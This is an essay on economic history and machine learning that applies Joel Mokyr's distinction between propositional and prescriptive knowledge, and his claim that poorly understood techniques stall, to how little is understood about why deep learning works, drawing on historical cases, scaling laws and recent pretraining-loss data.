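# Mokyr's Propositional and Prescriptive Knowledge, and the Narrow Epistemic Base of Deep Learning

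## Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge and the epistemic base

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides what a society knows about nature and how to act on it into propositional and prescriptive knowledge. Propositional knowledge (Ω, omega) covers facts and beliefs about the natural world, and prescriptive knowledge (λ, lambda) covers instructions for doing things. Mokyr developed the division to explain modern economic growth. It is also relevant to deep learning, the method behind most current AI, because engineers can carry it out far better than anyone can explain it.

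Mokyr was born in Leiden in 1946 and teaches at Northwestern University and Tel Aviv University. In 2025 he received half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites for sustained growth through technology. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of growth. Mokyr set out his framework at book length in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), where he argued that the West grew rich over the past two centuries partly because new technical ideas appeared and partly because more people had access to them.

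The puzzle behind the book is why growth lasted. Europe had seen bursts of invention before, most notably in the fifteenth century, when printers adopted movable type, founders learned to cast iron, and shipbuilding and navigation improved. Those bursts ended before producing lasting growth. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), Mokyr therefore held that the "true question" about the Industrial Revolution is why it continued beyond about 1820. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* (2003), he imagined a Europe that moved from wool to cotton and from muscle power to stationary steam engines, and then kept those techniques for good. Instead the improvements kept coming. According to the published version (Mokyr, 2005), average growth rose from 0.15–0.20 percent a year, with frequent setbacks, to a much steadier 1.5 percent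 or more. His explanation starts from what people before 1750 did not know. They made many things well, but they lived in a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy".

### Propositional and prescriptive knowledge

Mokyr takes the term "useful knowledge" from the economist Simon Kuznets and narrows it to knowledge of natural phenomena that people might manipulate, such as materials, energy and living things. This excludes knowledge of law, prices and institutions, however much it matters for growth, and psychology is a borderline case. A society's useful knowledge is all such knowledge in its members' heads or in storage devices such as books and drawings, so a society knows something as soon as one member does.

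Ω is the part of useful knowledge that "describes and catalogues natural phenomena and the relationships between them" (Mokyr 2002, *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*). It consists of observations, measurements and classifications, and the regularities and laws that make sense of them. Ω includes science, but also much that nobody would call science, such as the direction of the trade winds, the fact that oil lubricates, and the response of crops to fertilizer. When critics complained that his book had slighted craftsmen, Mokyr replied in *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2007) that artisanal knowledge was "very much part of" Ω. The Nobel Prize's popular background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), defines propositional knowledge more narrowly than Mokyr does, as a description of regularities that demonstrates *why* something works. Much of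 what eighteenth-century naturalists added to Ω came from counting, cataloguing and classifying things without explaining them.

The unit of λ is the technique, a set of instructions, much like a recipe, for producing a good or service. The instructions may be written in a manual or exist only as practised skill. λ is the set of all techniques that a society could carry out if it wanted to, and people use only a small fraction of them at any time. Mokyr distinguishes a technique from the object it involves. A piano, for example, is an artefact, and the pianist, the tuner and the removal crew each apply a different technique to it.

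Mokyr tells the two kinds of knowledge apart with a test from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A proposition about nature can be right or wrong, whereas an action can only succeed or fail. (The 2005 chapter applies "right or wrong" to prescriptive knowledge, which must be a slip, since Mokyr's 1999 and 2002 papers apply it to Ω.) Polanyi noticed that patent law makes a similar distinction. Inventors can patent inventions, which add to λ, but scientists cannot patent discoveries, which add to Ω. Neptune and the structure of DNA existed before anyone found them, while diesel engines did not exist until someone invented them.

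Mokyr says that "knowledge" here amounts to belief, so Ω can include false statements, although Polanyi's test might suggest that only correct ones belong. For centuries physicians treated patients on the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, and that theory was part of Ω for as long as people held it. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy likewise supported practical techniques. An epistemologist would refuse to call either theory knowledge, but the looser usage is useful to historians because people in the past acted on what they believed, and some techniques resting on false beliefs worked.

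The division also resembles one that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous in 1949, between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Ryle, however, warned against splitting the two within one person. A good chess player does not first consult a proposition and then carry it out. If skilled action always needed a prior act of thinking, that thinking could also be done well or badly, so it would need another act of thinking before it, and so on without end. Mokyr accepts that the split may fail for an individual but argues that it holds for a society. He typed his 1999 paper on a computer whose physics he barely understood, but somebody had to understand it for the computer to exist. The people who know why a technique works can therefore be different from the people who use it, and a historian can ask how much the first group knows and how easily that knowledge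 reaches the second.

Mokyr's distinction does not exactly match Ryle's. Ryle's "knowing how" is a person's ability, whereas λ consists of instructions, so it includes even an archived recipe that no living cook has tried. Ryle's notion is closer to what Mokyr calls competence, which he separates from both Ω and λ.

### What supports a technique

The epistemic base of a technique is the part of Ω that supports it, meaning knowledge of the natural regularities the technique relies on. The base is wide when people understand a lot about how and why the technique works, and narrow when they understand little. Mokyr gives no unit of width, so comparing two bases takes judgement.

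Mokyr counts the catalogue of working techniques as part of Ω, because "this procedure works" is itself a statement about nature. Every working technique therefore has, by definition, an epistemic base with at least one element. If people know only that a technique works, Mokyr calls it a singleton technique, after the mathematical name for a set with one member.

Mokyr's leading example is Edward Jenner's vaccination against smallpox in 1796, which worked very well even though nobody knew about viruses or immunity. Even this technique's epistemic base had slightly more than one element, because Jenner drew on an observation, already common in dairy country, that people who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox. In 2005 Mokyr wrote, more cautiously, that "next to nothing" was known about such techniques. It seems best to treat the pure singleton as a limit that real techniques approach.

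The minimum epistemic base is the least a society must know before anyone can invent a technique. For some techniques luck is enough, and the minimum is a singleton. Others need much more. Mokyr finds it hard to imagine anyone inventing magnetic resonance imaging by trial and error, with no idea why it worked. The actual base can be larger than the minimum, and it has no upper limit, because people can always learn more about the processes involved. Having the minimum does not guarantee the invention. The Romans, for example, knew about glass and optics but never made eyeglasses. Mokyr cares about the width of the base chiefly because he holds that techniques with narrow bases soon stop improving.

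Width measures how much people know about a technique. Tightness measures how firmly they believe what they know, and it has two dimensions, confidence and consensus. A belief is tight when people are sure of it and few others hold views that contradict it. Techniques can be tight too, meaning that people agree that they work. Observation is often enough to produce this agreement, as when people saw that laser printers were better than dot-matrix ones without needing a theory of printing.

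Many techniques offer no such demonstration. A patient who recovers after taking a remedy might have recovered anyway, and a farmer's good harvest may owe more to the weather than to the new fertilizer. Mokyr argues that people judge such techniques largely by their epistemic base, and accept them more readily when that base is tighter. The nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he had known why and been able to prove that dangerous bacteria existed. People accepted vaccination without a theory because it was plainly superior.

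A remedy that visibly works does not always spread, though. The Dutch East India Company kept citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-seventeenth century to protect its crews from scurvy, and Mokyr notes that the remedy failed to catch on even though it obviously worked.

A technique's success can also increase confidence in the theory behind it. When campaigns against insects reduced yellow fever and malaria, they helped persuade people that insects carry those diseases. Mokyr admits that this inference is logically shaky, since a technique can work even if the theory behind it is false. People who believed that bad air from swamps caused malaria, for example, drained the swamps with considerable success.

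Access costs are the time, effort or money it takes someone to find out whether an answer exists, locate it, acquire it and check that it is correct. Tightness lowers access costs because tight knowledge is easier to check. The access cost that matters is usually that of the person who can learn the thing most easily. Most people would struggle to learn the equations of quantum mechanics, but a society that needs them can ask a physicist. Printing, technical encyclopedias and the habit of publishing scientific results openly lowered access costs, while secrecy and jargon raise them. If they rise high enough, Mokyr says, the knowledge has in effect disappeared.

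Competence is what a person needs to carry out an existing technique. It includes the ability to read and interpret the instructions, and the tacit knowledge that they leave out. Mokyr compares the difference between inventing a technique and executing it to the difference between composing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata and playing it. A doctor can prescribe aspirin and a patient can take it without understanding its biochemistry, but a chemist trying to design a painkiller with fewer side effects may well need to understand it. Mokyr attributes Britain's early industrial lead partly to the competence of its craftsmen, who could build other people's designs to specification.

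### Applying the terms

When a plumber mends a leaking pipe, the procedure belongs to λ, and the plumber's skill in carrying it out is competence. The hydraulics and materials science that explain why the joint holds belong to Ω. A plumber can train without them, though Mokyr thinks that more of the underlying knowledge generally improves skills. Someone who knows neither subject could even improve the repair by luck, but this becomes less likely as the problem gets more complex and as earlier lucky finds accumulate.

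A cake recipe is a pure example of λ. Like all instructions, it is incomplete, because the writer assumes that the cook knows how much a cup is and can tell when water boils. "Heat sets egg white" is a proposition about nature, so it belongs to Ω even if only one cook has noticed it.

A table of material strengths also belongs to Ω, though it is easier to misclassify because engineers use it constantly and it contains no explanations. An entry giving the load at which an oak beam breaks can be right or wrong, but it cannot succeed or fail. The procedures for choosing a beam with the table and for breaking test beams to fill it in belong to λ. Mokyr points out that before scientists began to analyse the strength of materials in the early nineteenth century, this kind of knowledge lay with carpenters and engineers who judged by instinct from buildings they had seen. That knowledge was already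 part of Ω.

Mokyr wrote these definitions years before deep learning became common, so fitting a neural network into them is an application of his framework and not his own claim. A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The weights, or parameters, start out as random numbers, and a large network has billions of them. To train it, engineers feed in examples and measure the error as a single number, the loss L. A procedure called backpropagation uses calculus to work out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The computer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

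θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The computer repeats this step many times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and in the first and longest phase of training the loss measures how badly the network predicted the next fragment.

The training method belongs to λ. One team can write it down as a list of steps, another can follow it, and a training run succeeds or fails. Following it also takes competence, for instance in choosing the step size or deciding what to do when the loss suddenly jumps. Knowledge of why the method works belongs to Ω. This includes any explanation of why its small adjustments lead to good weights, and why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. It also includes measured but unexplained regularities, such as scaling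 laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These resemble the table of strengths. Knowledge about networks can belong to Ω even though they are man-made, since Mokyr places even the thermodynamic cycle of the internal combustion engine there.

The trained network is hard to classify in Mokyr's scheme. The file of weights is an artefact, like the piano. Running it means executing a very long series of arithmetic steps that no person composed, which looks like a technique. One could also regard the weights as a store of Ω, because they hold regularities picked up from the data. But Mokyr holds that stored knowledge is meaningless unless it can pass to a person. On his terms, the regularities inside a network would count as part of a society's Ω only to the extent that somebody can extract them, and the access costs for most of the weights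 in a large network are currently enormous.

Deep learning rests on calculus, linear algebra and statistics, so it is not a singleton technique. Its minimum epistemic base was substantial, since it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered backpropagation without calculus. Calling its base narrow would have to mean that people know little beyond that minimum about why trained networks perform as well as they do.

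## Why poorly understood techniques are said to stall

Mokyr holds that inventions with a narrow epistemic base "tend to lead to technological stasis fairly soon after their emergence". People may keep using such a technique for centuries, but they stop improving it, finding new uses for it or adapting it to new conditions. In his 2003 paper, Mokyr compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor of production, such as land. A farmer who keeps hiring workers for the same field gets less extra grain from each one. Likewise, inventors who keep working on a technique without learning more about why it works make smaller and smaller improvements, and may eventually reach a limit. Learning more about a technique also has diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point it does little to make the technique more productive.

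### The argument

Mokyr's reasons for expecting a stall are spread over several papers. Put together, they give roughly this argument:

1. To improve a technique, people have to search among variants of it, and most variants are no better than what they already have.
2. People who know why the technique works can discard many variants without trying them.
3. People who don't know why it works waste most of their trials, and once they have found the easy improvements, further ones become rare.
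4. Each trial costs a substantial amount of time, money or material.

If all four premises hold, further improvement eventually costs more than it is worth.

Mokyr uses alchemy to show how knowledge can save people from wasted effort. Isaac Newton and other leading minds of the Scientific Revolution spent years trying to turn base metals into gold. By the nineteenth century, chemists knew enough to see that this was a waste of talent. Mokyr adds that an inventor who knows why something works is better at adjusting its parameters and fixing its faults.

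Mokyr's conclusion that poorly understood techniques stall depends on an assumption he never states, that each trial takes a lot of time or money. He hardly needed to state it for the period he studies, since a trial usually meant building a furnace, growing a crop or treating a patient. But if trials become quick and inexpensive enough, people can keep improving a technique they do not understand.

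Knowing which choices matter can greatly shorten trial and error. Suppose a potter is developing a glaze and faces ten choices, such as the type of clay and the firing temperature, with three possible settings for each. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At one firing a week, trying them all would take more than 1,100 years. If the potter knows that six of the choices make no difference, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, which would take about a year and a half. A machine that could test one combination per second would get through all 59,049 in under 17 hours, so the potter's knowledge would hardly matter. But with twenty choices there would be almost 3.5 billion combinations, and the same machine would need about 110 years.

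The example exaggerates how much ignorance slows the potter, because the potter does not have to try every combination. If the choices don't affect one another, the potter can vary them one at a time and find the best glaze in 21 firings, one to start with and two more for each choice. Knowing that six choices are irrelevant would then save only twelve firings. This knowledge helps much more when the choices interact, for instance when the best temperature depends on the clay.

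Fleming and Sorenson (2004) provide some direct evidence for this in *Science as a map in technological search*, which treats invention as a search among combinations of components. They argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations and away from fruitless ones, and that it helps most when the components are "highly coupled". Their analysis of patent data supports this. They also suggest that science motivates inventors to continue after failures. If so, people without a theory may give up sooner, which would give Mokyr another reason to expect a stall. Their evidence supports the claim that understanding makes search more efficient, but it does not show that techniques stop improving without it.

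### Vaccination, canning, waterwheels and breeding

Jenner's smallpox vaccination is one of Mokyr's clearest cases of a stall. Mokyr notes that it led to no other vaccines until the triumph of germ theory, most of a century later. Smallpox outbreaks due to ignorance and misuse also remained common until the end of the nineteenth century. This fits the argument, because people who did not know how vaccination worked had little idea where to look for a second vaccine, and trials on patients were slow and dangerous. But luck may be part of the explanation, since few other diseases offer a starting point as convenient as cowpox.

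Canning, by contrast, improved quickly even though it was poorly understood. Mokyr recounts that Nicolas Appert began preserving food by cooking it and sealing it in glass containers in 1795, long before anyone knew that microbes caused spoilage. In 1812 Peter Durand suggested tin-plated cans, which soon proved better, and by 1814 Bryan Donkin was supplying canned soups and meats to the Royal Navy. These improvements were to the container, however, and metalworkers already knew a lot about containers. A technique's epistemic base can evidently be wider for some parts than for others, and people can make progress on the parts they understand.

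Waterwheels improved a great deal in the eighteenth century, when both engineers and mathematicians were studying them. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) reports that traditional wheels captured about 30–40 percent of the water's energy, while later designs captured 60–80 percent. The engineer John Smeaton did much of the experimental work in the 1750s. According to Mokyr, Smeaton found that overshot wheels, turned from above by the weight of falling water, were about two-thirds efficient, while undershot wheels, pushed from below by the current, were only about one-third efficient. He then saw the potential of the breast wheel, which also used the water's weight but could be built at most sites that had previously suited only undershot wheels.

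It is less clear that engineers made this progress by learning *why* waterwheels work. Drawing on the historian Terry Reynolds, Koschnick notes that the early theoretical predictions were usually wrong but still useful, because they gave engineers specific questions to investigate with systematic experiments, measurements and working models. Mokyr says that Smeaton asked "how much" and "under which conditions" without worrying much about why. So Ω grew, but the most useful additions were measured regularities, and an explanation came later. Working models also made each trial far cheaper than building a full-size wheel, so we can't credit the whole improvement to better knowledge.

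Selective breeding is a harder case for Mokyr. Farmers transformed dogs, cattle and wheat over thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They could do so because each trial took little extra work. Animals and plants reproduce anyway, each generation differs slightly from the last, and a breeder only has to keep the best. Progress was slow, but it continued without a theory. Mokyr could reply that breeders knew that offspring tend to resemble their parents, which he counts as propositional knowledge (Ω). But that is a very narrow epistemic base for such a long run of improvement.

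### The steam engine and the feedback loop

The steam engine is Mokyr's favourite example of how the two kinds of knowledge help each other. In a 2025 newsletter interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, he says the engine depended on three insights from seventeenth-century science: the properties of steam, the fact that we live at the bottom of an atmosphere, and the possibility of a vacuum.

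Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. In practice, as Koschnick notes, pumps failed above about ten metres. Evangelista Torricelli explained why in the 1640s. Water rises in a pump because the weight of the atmosphere pushes it up, and that weight can support only about ten metres of water. Otto von Guericke then showed how strong this pressure was by pumping the air out of two joined metal hemispheres, which teams of horses struggled to pull apart.

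Knowledge of steam developed separately. A translation of Hero of Alexandria's *Pneumatics* appeared in 1575 and drew attention to steam as something people could control. By 1601, according to Mokyr, Giambattista della Porta had described a device based on the idea that steam is evaporated water and leaves a vacuum when it condenses.

Thomas Newcomen used these ideas in his engine of 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Newcomen was an artisan, not a scholar, and Mokyr says only that the basic idea "filtered down" to him.

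The engine then gave scientists a new problem: how much work can a given amount of heat produce? Sadi Carnot tackled this in 1824. He argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates, and not on whether it uses steam, air or some other substance. In modern notation, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. This is just the kind of knowledge that narrows a search. A designer who knows it can stop looking for a better fluid as a way around the limit, and concentrate on widening the temperature difference. Mokyr notes that Carnot's work was ignored in France but attracted more interest in Britain, where engineers were building very large engines. James Joule and Rudolf Clausius later helped turn the subject into the science of thermodynamics, which Rudolf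 Diesel used to design his engine. In the Aventine interview, Mokyr concludes that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science.

The story also raises a difficulty for the stall argument. More than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's book, and in that time James Watt and others made the engine far more efficient without thermodynamics. Arguably their epistemic base was already fairly wide, since they knew about atmospheric pressure and Watt was close to Joseph Black, a leading scientist of the day. But if so, it is hard to say how narrow a base must be before a technique stalls, or how soon the stall should come.

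Mokyr describes the process behind this history as a feedback loop, in which growth in Ω makes work on λ more productive and vice versa. Techniques can contribute to Ω by raising new questions, as the steam engine did, or by providing better instruments, such as Joseph J. Lister's improved microscope, which Mokyr credits with making bacteriology possible. The loop can end a stall, because a technique that starts with a narrow base may itself lead people to widen it. Mokyr says that epistemic bases often widened after an invention appeared, sometimes as a direct result of it. He argues that before the eighteenth century the loop was too weak to overcome the forces that ended earlier bursts of growth, such as rising population and resistance from established interests.

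### Koschnick's test of the loop

The economist Julius Koschnick ran the first quantitative test of whether the loop existed. His paper first appeared in December 2025, and he revised it in November 2026. He starts from 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, together with short descriptions of English patents from 1700 onward. Titles were much longer then, averaging about 55 words, and worked like short abstracts. Koschnick assigns applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias to Ω, and technical publications, navigation, scientific instruments and patents to λ. Most of the titles belong to neither group. The main estimates use 3,119 titles and patents in λ and 2,940 titles in Ω.

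Few historical texts cite one another in a way that researchers can count, so Koschnick measures influence through similarity of meaning. A language model trained on historical English converts each title into a list of 768 numbers, such that titles with similar meanings get similar lists. He then calculates two scores:

- **Innovation** is a title's similarity to later titles in its own field (over the next twenty years), divided by its similarity to earlier titles in that field. A title scores high if it differs from what came before and resembles what came after.
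- **Received spillover** measures how much a title draws on the other kind of knowledge. For a technical book, it is the book's similarity to the previous twenty years of Ω, divided by the similarity of comparable earlier technical books to that same body of work.

Finally, he asks whether titles with more spillover were also more innovative than others from the same field and year.

Before 1720, technical works that drew more on propositional knowledge (Ω) were less innovative. Koschnick suggests that immature theories may have misled people and that some applications were impractical, such as a burning glass for melting metals. The relationship changed in the 1720s and 1730s and was positive from about 1740. Spillover from prescriptive knowledge (λ) to Ω had a neutral relationship with innovation until 1740, then a positive one. In 1760–1779, a doubling of spillover from Ω to λ was associated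 with a 10.6 percent higher innovation score, and a doubling from λ to Ω with an 8.3 percent higher score. Among 784 patents, the corresponding figure for spillover from Ω was 9.37 percent, but only in 1760–1779.

Changes in writing style might have raised both scores. As a placebo test, Koschnick repeated the analysis with spillovers from fields that should not have mattered, such as poetry and drama. None showed the same rise. He then compared the results with spillovers from all 44 other subject classes in the catalogue. For 1760–1779, none had an effect as large as those between Ω and λ, giving a p-value of 0.022 in each direction, about the lowest possible with that many comparisons. The positive results for the later eighteenth century also held when he had a language model rewrite every title in a simpler style.

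This is good evidence that the relationship between the two kinds of knowledge changed about when Mokyr says it did. The innovation score is noisy, though. Its raw correlation with citations to patents from 1720–1799 is only 0.02, compared with 0.25 for modern patents. Koschnick also stresses that the results are associations and do not show that a particular spillover caused a particular innovation. He found no significant effect for textile patents, even though textiles were central to the Industrial Revolution.

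Koschnick's study tests the loop but not the claim that poorly understood techniques stall. Testing that claim would require following individual techniques over time to see whether those with narrow epistemic bases stopped improving sooner. The study also leaves out medicine, which includes Mokyr's vaccination example.

### Objections and replies

Many historians have argued that science contributed little to early industry. Charles Gillispie pointed out that most scientists of the time worked on subjects with limited practical use, such as astronomy and botany. Mokyr largely accepts this, saying that few important inventions came directly from scientific discoveries and that science did not become decisive even for some industries until after 1870. As late as 1790, chemists could not help manufacturers much with basic questions such as why colours faded. But Mokyr replies that Ω includes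 far more than science, and that scientists also contributed habits of measurement, experiment and open publication.

Other critics give more of the credit to skilled artisans. In his 2007 reply, Mokyr agrees that artisans made many improvements and that some, including Newcomen, were great inventors. But he argues that a society relying only on artisanal knowledge will eventually settle into a technological equilibrium. Southern and Eastern Asia had many highly skilled artisans, as did France, which struggled for decades to match Britain's steam engines and ironmaking. If skilled artisans had been enough, he says, the Industrial Revolution could have happened centuries earlier. In 1786 three French scientists published a paper establishing the role of carbon in steel, and Mokyr thinks the industry would have found it hard to progress without this knowledge, though Henry Bessemer's process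 came only many years later. Mokyr also concedes that the first advances came on easier problems, which people could solve "even without a wide epistemic base". This is consistent with the stall argument but leaves open how long the easy progress can last.

The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. In his account, British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal. Mokyr had responded to price-based explanations in general before Allen's 2009 book. He accepts that prices and incentives matter, and that prices help determine which techniques people develop from the knowledge they have, but he thinks they cannot explain why the inventions kept coming when earlier waves had died out. Koschnick says the two accounts are compatible. Still, prices complicate any test of the stall argument, because people may stop improving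 a technique once that stops being profitable, however well they understand it.

The most serious problem, in my view of the logic, is circularity.

Ω is so broad that a historian can nearly always find something in it that supported a successful technique. Since Mokyr gives no measure of width, nothing prevents a historian from deciding after the fact that a technique's base was wide enough because the technique kept improving, or too narrow because it stalled. Mokyr comes close to admitting the problem when he asks how anyone can define "what could be known" at a given time.

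Historians can avoid circular reasoning by naming the relevant knowledge and dating it independently of the technique's success. Mokyr does this in response to claims that balloons could have been invented centuries earlier, pointing out that Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen only in 1766 and that a cousin told Joseph Montgolfier about the new work on gases. This approach has a mixed record when used to predict stalls. In 1800, an observer could have correctly predicted that no other vaccines would soon follow the smallpox vaccine, because nobody knew what caused the disease. But nobody knew how inheritance worked either, and an observer who concluded that breeders would soon stop improving their animals would have been wrong.

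## How much is known about why deep learning works

In December 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a "Test of Time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In their talk they compared machine learning to alchemy because it produced practical results by methods nobody could properly explain. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, which worked very well although researchers did not understand it. They also said that changing the order in which a computer adds up a list of numbers could lead training to a very different solution. A week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they said that they had not meant "alchemy" as a pejorative.

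Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering artefacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had done real damage. He blamed this kind of attitude for leading the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution.

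In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what LeCun had presumably picked up by running more experiments than almost anyone. LeCun also wanted better understanding, so the two disagreed less than it seemed. In Mokyr's terms, Rahimi was complaining about high access costs as well as a narrow epistemic base, because some of the relevant knowledge existed but was in a few people's heads.

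### Testing the steam-engine comparison

LeCun was right that the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, but some of the relevant propositional knowledge (Ω) came before the engine. Earlier discoveries about atmospheric pressure explained, at least roughly, why Newcomen's piston moved.

Deep learning has something similar for a single step of training. If the computer shifts the weights θ by a small amount against the slope of the loss, calculus gives

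L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≈ L(θ) − η‖∇L(θ)‖²

The last term is a step size multiplied by a squared length, so it is positive unless the slope is zero. A small enough step therefore reduces the loss. This explains why a network improves on its training examples, but not why it avoids getting stuck at poor weights or why it then does well on examples it has never seen, which is the purpose of training. Arguably, a well-informed engineer in 1712 had a better idea of why a steam engine worked than anyone now has of why a language model works.

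### What researchers know and don't know

Engineers measure a network's performance on new examples with a method from statistics, holding some data back from training and testing the network on it. Explaining that performance is harder. Classical theory has a good explanation for simple models. A model with few adjustable parameters can't fit random noise, so if it fits many examples it has probably found a real pattern. This reasoning doesn't apply to large neural networks, because they can fit random noise. When Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Yet the same networks generalise when trained on real labels. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that neural networks both train and generalise better than the classical theories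 can guarantee or explain.

Researchers know much more about how performance changes with scale. A typical scaling law has the form

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. L∞ is the irreducible error, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible error. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power.

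A scaling law can be right or wrong, so it counts as Ω, as Smeaton's waterwheel measurements did, even though it doesn't explain why the pattern it describes holds. Such measurements can also mislead. The first widely used scaling laws favoured very large models, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same computing power.

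However, scaling laws are less general than Carnot's limit, which applies to every heat engine. A scaling law describes a particular training recipe, and a better recipe may follow a curve with lower loss.

Theory has contributed more directly to choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the step size, and this is a clear case of Ω improving a technique. The best settings for a small network are often wrong for a large one, and searching for them again at full size takes far too much computation. Part of the solution came from studying imaginary networks with infinitely wide layers. Simon and colleagues recount that when theorists scaled the final layer's weights by 1/√width, the weights of very wide networks hardly changed during training, so the hidden layers learned no new features. When they scaled by 1/width instead, the weights changed more and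 the networks learned features. Extending this idea to deep networks produced a set of rules called the Maximal Update Parameterization, under which good settings for a small network remain good for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) used such rules to transfer settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model to one with 6.7 billion parameters.

Much less is known about which abilities a network will acquire. A scaling law predicts the loss, but not whether a model with that loss can prove theorems or break into computers. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers also can't say what most of the parameters in a large model represent,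 even though they can read the value of every one.

So the epistemic base is fairly wide for the training step and for the effects of scale, and narrow for generalisation and abilities.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think this will change. They believe a mathematical theory of how networks train is beginning to emerge, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". Measured laws and the work on hyperparameters are two of their five lines of evidence.

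Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has no non-linear rule in any layer. It can only compute what a single layer could, but it still trains in a complicated way because the layers' weights multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. Some researchers suspect that this helps the networks separate signal from noise, which would partly explain why they generalise.

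A further line of evidence is that networks become simpler to analyse in extreme cases, such as infinite width. Researchers have also learned something about networks of ordinary size from the work on infinite width. In one experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. The multiplier alone determined whether the network learned the underlying features.

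Different networks trained in different settings often behave alike and develop similar internal representations, which suggests that there is something general to explain.

One objection to seeking a theory of deep learning is that neural networks are black boxes. Simon and colleagues reply that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the equations and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that a large model has hundreds of billions of interacting parameters, and they agree that a theory tracking each one is all but hopeless. But physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule. Others object that a theory wouldn't matter much in practice. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer as cases where theory already does.

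They acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and even suggest that the mysteries are deeper now than one or two decades ago. The solvable cases also leave out important things. Networks that theorists have made linear in their parameters don't learn features, and each of the more realistic toy models captures only part of what happens. The paper is good evidence that Ω is growing, though its title is still a prediction.

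### Has the predicted stall occurred?

If techniques with narrow bases stop improving fairly soon, we might expect deep learning to do the same. The best public evidence on this is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first phase of a language model's training, and OpenAI measured these losses on a sample of its own code.

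The measure is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then averaging the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct fragment.

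In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

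OpenAI's models improved greatly in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although their loss differed little, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. In late 2025, these data could therefore have suggested a stall. The models improved because engineers had turned to reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise reports that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, except on an index based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

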